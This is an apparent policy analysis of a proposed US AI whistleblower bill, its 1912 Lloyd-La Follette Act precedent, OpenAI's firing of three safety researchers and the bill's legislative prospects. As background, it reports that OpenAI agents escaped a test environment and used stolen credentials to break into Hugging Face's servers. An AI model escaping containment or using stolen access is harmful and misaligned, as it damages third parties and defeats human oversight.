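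### If she had gone to an outside evaluator

The outcome depends heavily on whom she tells. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that involved an outside evaluator rather than Congress. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organization.

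The background to the bill was a security failure that OpenAI revealed in July. A group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the two sides disagree about what happened next. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, and gave no further details. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing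 material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what the researchers had shared.

That leaves too little evidence to judge who is right. But even if the researchers' account is correct, the AI bill would probably not have protected their communications with METR, which is not part of Congress, a regulator or a law enforcement agency. The bill also protects reports to people "working for" the company who have authority to investigate misconduct. The researchers could argue that this covered METR's staff, since OpenAI had brought them in to investigate, but the provision seems meant for colleagues, and an independent nonprofit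 doesn't easily fit it.

If the researchers had sent the same material to a senator, the bill could have protected them, provided they reasonably believed that it showed a vulnerability or violation. OpenAI could still have tried to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway for breaking its information policies.

### What critics want changed

Most published criticism of the bill comes from people who want it to pass. Gitau and colleagues wrote for two organizations that support it, the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment.

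Gitau and colleagues object that the bill works only after someone has spoken. It makes a nondisclosure agreement unenforceable against a protected disclosure, but a company could still ask employees to sign one that appears to forbid talking to Congress. Employees who don't know that the agreement is unenforceable will stay quiet. The anti-gag provision requires a federal agency's agreement to tell employees about their rights, but the AI bill has no such requirement. They would copy an SEC rule that prohibits agreements impeding reports to the SEC, whether or not the agreements have silenced anyone. In fiscal year 2024, one case under that rule ended in an $18 million penalty. Copying that rule seems the most valuable of their proposals, because restrictive agreements were the sponsors' reason for the bill.

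The bill also doesn't clearly protect outside evaluators. A researcher at an organization like METR may see evidence that an AI company has misreported its test results, but she may not work for that company or be paid by it. If the company cuts off her access after she goes to Congress, the bill gives her no clear claim. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone to whom a company grants access to a nonpublic system under a written agreement. That would protect METR's staff when they report to Congress. To protect an OpenAI employee who reports to METR, Congress would also have to add evaluators to the list of recipients.

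The bill also does not protect a worker who goes to the press or the public. Gitau and colleagues would protect her if official channels had failed, if she reasonably believed that they would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious. Bullock and Arnold defend the narrower list. They argue that too broad a law could let a disgruntled employee hand technical secrets to competitors, and that limiting reports of danger to government officials and people inside the company reduces that risk. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* also credits the bill with safeguarding employers' legitimate interests, and prefers it to California's law because the bill protects more people and more kinds of disclosure. The risk to trade secrets is a good reason for caution about protecting disclosures to the press. It is a weaker reason not to protect disclosures to an evaluator the company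 has let in, since a confidentiality agreement can bind the evaluator too.

Other proposals would widen what workers can report. The bill covers violations of federal law but not of state law, although the states have passed most of the specific rules on AI safety. Luskin would add breaches of a company's own safety procedures, such as the rushed testing before the 2024 release of GPT-4 Omni that OpenAI employees described to the press. The current text would protect an engineer who reports either problem only if it also involves a federal violation, a security lapse or a substantial and specific danger.

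Gitau and colleagues would also increase the penalties for retaliation and make it easier to prove. They propose fines of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, prison terms for individuals who retaliate deliberately, and a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a disclosure is retaliation. They also propose temporary permission to stay and work for workers on visas, who may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs. These changes would do more to deter retaliation, but they would also weaken one of the bill's political advantages. Bullock and Arnold attribute the bill's prospects partly to how little it requires of companies, and in mid-2025 they found almost no vocal opposition from industry.

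### Where the bill stands

Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the same day. *S. 1792*, a page on the unofficial tracker Legisletter, showed no further action as of June 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the House companion, H.R. 3460. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, and both will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

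In June 2026, Grassley and Coons also tried a faster route, proposing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress almost always passes. The original bill already covers contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with adding them. The amendment is probably SA 6115, which the Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists under the two senators' names. The Senate ordered SA 6115 "to lie on the table", which means that the Senate had neither approved nor rejected it and a senator could call it up later.

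Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version of the defense bill in July over the war in Iran, and the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, as Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, were still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's draft, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet passed a version. The amendment can become law this way only if it is in the text the two chambers finally agree on.

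A third proposal, the Great American AI Act, includes its own whistleblower protections. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the broad discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that it would also block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, including the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Workers could gain federal protection but lose some of what SB 53 gives them, depending on how much state law the final text blocked. A coalition of whistleblower groups had anticipated this kind of trade-off in December 2025, when it wrote to Congress supporting the AI bill and opposing federal preemption of state AI laws.

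## How far the 1912 Act supports protection for AI workers

The 1912 Act does not cover workers at private AI companies, and the AI bill's sponsors do not appear to have publicly cited it in support of those workers. The idea that the Act supports the bill is an inference from the Act's history. People who invoke the Act today do so on behalf of federal employees.

### Who cites the Act

Grassley, the most prominent of them, cited the 1912 Act in his June 2026 letter to OPM, as he had in 2014, against the secrecy form that the Pentagon gave Ernest Fitzgerald. He makes a different case for the AI bill. In remarks his Senate office published in June 2025, he did not mention the Act. He called restrictive agreements "a violation of free speech" and described the government as a referee within the free enterprise system.

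In February 2026, the Government Accountability Project, a nonpartisan group that defends whistleblowers, relied on the Act to defend disclosures to Grassley. Whistleblowers had given him records of Arctic Frost, an FBI investigation into attempts to overturn the 2020 election, including grand jury material. Some commentators called this illegal, citing Justice Department memos that doubted whether the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covered such disclosures. The group replied, in a response reproduced in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *ICYMI* (2026), that federal employees do not need the 1989 law to talk to Congress, because the 1912 Act already protects them. The group recognized one exception, for classified information.

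Congress itself enacted the secrecy provisions of the grand jury rule in 1977, and the federal appeals court in Washington has treated them as a statute in public-records cases. The group's argument that grand jury secrecy rests on a court rule, which cannot override a statute, is therefore probably too simple.

In June 2025, the same group and 21 other organizations wrote to the Senate in support of the AI bill. Senator Chuck Grassley's office quoted their main argument, that insiders had warned about the risks of new technologies before regulators did. Neither the letter nor Grassley's comments on it mention the 1912 Act.

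### Federal employees who work on AI

The Act applies directly to most civilian federal employees who work on AI. Suppose a scientist at the Commerce Department tests a company's new model and finds that it will plan cyberattacks on a regional power grid. Section 7211 lets her tell a Senate committee without a subpoena or her superiors' approval. In a Senate speech, Grassley (2018) told FBI employees that they had the same right.

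If her agency then punished her, she would have to rely on the whistleblower statutes for a remedy, and they might not cover her. In 2015, a federal appeals court held that the 1989 Act did not protect an Internal Revenue Service agent who had reported alleged tax fraud by ExxonMobil, because the Act does not cover reports of purely private wrongdoing. She would be safer if she also reported that her agency had ignored the danger. Congress has tied § 7211 to a remedy for at least one group, FBI employees, by writing the section into the FBI's separate whistleblower law in 2016 (Whistleblower Network News, *Senator Grassley Reminds FBI Agents of Their Whistleblower Rights*).

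### The precedents that supporters cite

Supporters of the AI bill usually compare AI workers with workers in other risky industries. An article in the National Law Review lists laws that protect nuclear workers, airline workers, federal employees and workers on Wall Street. The National Whistleblower Center also uses the nuclear and airline examples, and Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* adds laws on food safety and money laundering. These sources overlap because Stephen Kohn, a partner at the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, chairs the Center. The firm has also represented OpenAI whistleblowers.

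The industry laws bind private employers and provide remedies, so they are good models for helping a worker who has lost her job, but they are weaker models for deciding what she may report. The airline law protects reports about violations of federal air safety rules, and Congress has not written comparable rules for AI models. The mail clerks' situation was closer to that of AI workers, because the gag orders kept the clerks from giving evidence while the House was considering a law on steel cars. The 1912 Act protected information that Congress needed before it made a rule.

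Congress passed Sarbanes–Oxley after Enron collapsed and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. Sayidali and colleagues cite this history to argue that Congress should protect AI workers before a comparable disaster.

Grassley often cites a much older precedent for whistleblowing in general. In 1777, ten sailors and marines on the warship *Warren* reported misconduct by their commander, and a criminal libel suit followed. The Continental Congress responded in July 1778 with a resolution on the duty to report misconduct to Congress or another proper authority. Grassley (2018), in *Grassley on the Importance and Responsibility of Congressional Oversight*, described the duty as one for citizens in the service of the United States, leaving out the words that extend it to "all other the inhabitants thereof". A resolution he submitted in 2026, the U.S. Senate's *Designating July 30,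 2026, as "National Whistleblower Appreciation Day"* (2026), includes those words.

The wording of the 1778 resolution helps the case for AI workers because it applies to private citizens. But the resolution concerned only misconduct by people in the government's service, and it imposed a duty to report without protecting private workers from their employers.

### The argument from precedent

The argument from the 1912 Act to the AI bill has four premises:

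1. Congress needs facts that only insiders hold.
2. Employers can keep those facts from Congress by threatening insiders or binding them to secrecy by contract.
3. Congress may forbid employers to do this.
4. Workers at AI companies now hold facts that Congress needs.

If all four are true, Congress has the power to protect AI workers who give it information, and it has much the same reason to do so as it had in 1912.

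The Supreme Court held in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), which Grassley quoted in his 2018 speech, that a legislature cannot legislate "wisely or effectively in the absence of information" about the conditions it wants to change. But the Court was explaining why Congress can compel people to testify. Congress can still need whistleblowers despite that power, because a committee would have to know that an AI company's test results were worth asking for before it subpoenaed them. Subpoenas can also be slow. Grassley recalled that the House spent seven years trying to enforce one against the Justice Department over Fast and Furious, a bungled gun-trafficking operation. A company might comply sooner, since it cannot claim executive privilege.

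#### Private employers and contracts

In 1911, Gompers could argue that Roosevelt and Taft had taken away a constitutional right. But an AI company cannot violate the right of petition, because the First Amendment restrains only the government. Grassley blurs this difference when he says that secrecy agreements violate free speech in both government and private business. Courts can enforce many private promises of secrecy. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not stop a man from suing newspapers that had promised him confidentiality and then printed his name.

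But the AI bill does not depend on the First Amendment. Congress can regulate private employment through its power over interstate commerce, as it did in Sarbanes–Oxley. Congress could not easily have done so in 1912. Four years earlier, in *Adair v. United States*, the Supreme Court had struck down a federal law that barred railroads from firing workers for joining a union, and the Court did not abandon that approach until the late 1930s. The Act's omission of private workers is therefore weak evidence that Congress thought they needed no protection.

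Both sides at the time treated private workers as freer than public workers, although private employers could fire them for almost any reason. Taft made this comparison in his "privileged class" speech. At the AFL's 1905 convention, a seamen's union delegate quoted in Milov's Knight First Amendment Institute essay demanded that public workers be "as free in the exercise of their rights" as a private corporation's employees. Federal employees are now freer than private workers to inform Congress.

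An AI engineer also signs a contract and may be very well paid, whereas Roosevelt imposed his ban on clerks who had no say in it. But Joseph Stewart's defense of the gag orders also rested on consent, and it did not persuade the House committee, partly because the orders also restricted what Congress could hear, or "deafened" it, in Milov's word. An engineer's agreement to keep her employer's secrets does not settle whether Congress should be able to hear from her. Her consent may also mean little if refusing to sign would cost her equity, as it could at OpenAI until 2024.

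The evidence that AI companies punish people for speaking out is weaker than the evidence about their agreements. Sayidali and colleagues point to a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Nothing in their account suggests that she had approached Congress.

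#### Information about private business

Congress creates federal agencies, funds them and supervises their work, so it can reasonably expect their employees to answer its questions. It does not supervise OpenAI in the same way, so the 1912 Act looks like a poor guide to private companies.

But the mail clerks also had information about private companies, and the "respectful relations" order of 1906 shielded the railroads as well as the Post Office. Congress wanted the clerks' evidence both to supervise the Post Office and to decide whether to require safer rail cars.

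This reply is only partly convincing, because the clerks worked for the government. The Act would not have protected a railroad mechanic who wrote to Congress about an unsafe mail car. The history shows that Congress wanted information about private businesses, but not that it wanted to protect those businesses' own workers when they supplied it. *McGrain* offers limited support, because the witness was a private banker, although the Senate was investigating the Justice Department. Congress can seek facts from private people when those facts bear on a law it could pass, and facts about AI safety clearly do.

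Trade secrets are a harder problem, because the Post Office had few of them. A company's model files may be worth billions of dollars, and an engineer who sends them to a senator cannot be sure that they will stay secret. The Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in debate, so a senator could read a trade secret aloud on the Senate floor without being liable for the damage. Grassley says his bill is not about "ending companies' rights to confidentiality". It would leave companies free to enforce their agreements against workers who went to competitors, but that would not help a company whose secrets a senator had made public.

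Committees can already demand the same secrets by subpoena, so the risk is not entirely new, but the bill would let an individual worker decide what to send. Congress faced a similar problem with classified information and created special procedures for intelligence employees who want to report to it. Here it could, for example, require workers to give the most sensitive files only to designated committee staff. In most cases, an engineer could describe a danger without sending the model.

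#### What AI workers know

Grassley says AI whistleblowers have already come to him, and he calls whistleblowers one of the best ways for Congress to keep pace with the industry. Sayidali and colleagues give the escape of OpenAI's agents as an example, saying that an employee who had seen the risk could have warned the government before the break-in at Hugging Face.

Many warnings about AI are predictions, though, whereas the Post Office could count its dead and injured clerks. That difference matters under the AI bill's "substantial and specific danger" standard. Courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak, as Sayidali and colleagues say, but in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit told judges to consider how likely the harm is and how soon it may occur. Under that approach, an engineer whose tests show that a model can attack a power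 grid today would have a strong claim to protection, while one who fears that AI systems will escape human control in ten years would have a weaker one.

Section 7211 has no such threshold, so as a precedent it would support a broader right than the AI bill offers. An AI company's internal forecast of how many jobs its products will eliminate is roughly comparable to Richard Foster's Medicare estimate, but the bill would probably not protect an economist who sent that forecast to Congress. That limit is reasonable for a private company, because Congress has a weaker claim to a company's business plans than to the government's estimates of what public programs will cost.

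### Two readings of the Act

How far the Act supports protection for AI workers also depends on its purpose. Grassley and Louis Fisher treat it mainly as a separation-of-powers measure, because it stops the president from controlling what Congress learns about the executive branch. Milov argues that this reading has obscured the Act's origins in the labor movement, which also won protection for postal unions in section 6. In her account, whistleblowing began in collective struggles at work rather than in individual conscience.

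Later events support Milov. After the Act passed, a breakaway clerks' union that the Department had tried to suppress joined the AFL and made the *Harpoon* its official paper. In 1917 the AFL also chartered the more conservative Railway Mail Association, which by then admitted only white members. By the end of the decade, every branch of the postal service had some tie to the AFL. But the text of the Act gives some support to the separation-of-powers reading, because Congress limited the union protection to postal employees but gave the right to inform Congress to the whole civil service. Milov does not treat the two readings as incompatible, and describes the Act as a victory for Congress as well as for the clerks and the unions.

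On the separation-of-powers reading, the Act mainly supports protecting federal employees who work on AI. It supports protecting private engineers only through the general point that Congress needs information. A law that protects individual disclosures to Congress, as the AI bill would, is enough to meet that need.

The labor reading is easier to extend to private companies, because the AFL rejected the distinction between public and private employment. Private employers seem to have seen a connection, since James Emery of the National Association of Manufacturers testified against the bill. But the labor reading also implies more than the AI bill provides, including requiring employers to give reasons for dismissals and protecting workers who organize. Milov does not go that far. She closes by suggesting that stronger rights for all workers may be the best whistleblower protection, but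 she is discussing only the public sector.

Congress has since given private-sector workers some of what the AFL wanted. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most of them when they act together to improve their working conditions, and the Supreme Court held in 1978 that this can include appeals to lawmakers. That could help AI workers who speak as a group, as the 13 signatories of the "right to warn" letter did. But the 1935 law excludes supervisors and independent contractors, and it might not cover engineers who warn about a danger to the public rather than to themselves. The mail clerks could more easily argue that they and the public were both in danger, because the wooden cars in which clerks had died ran on passenger trains.
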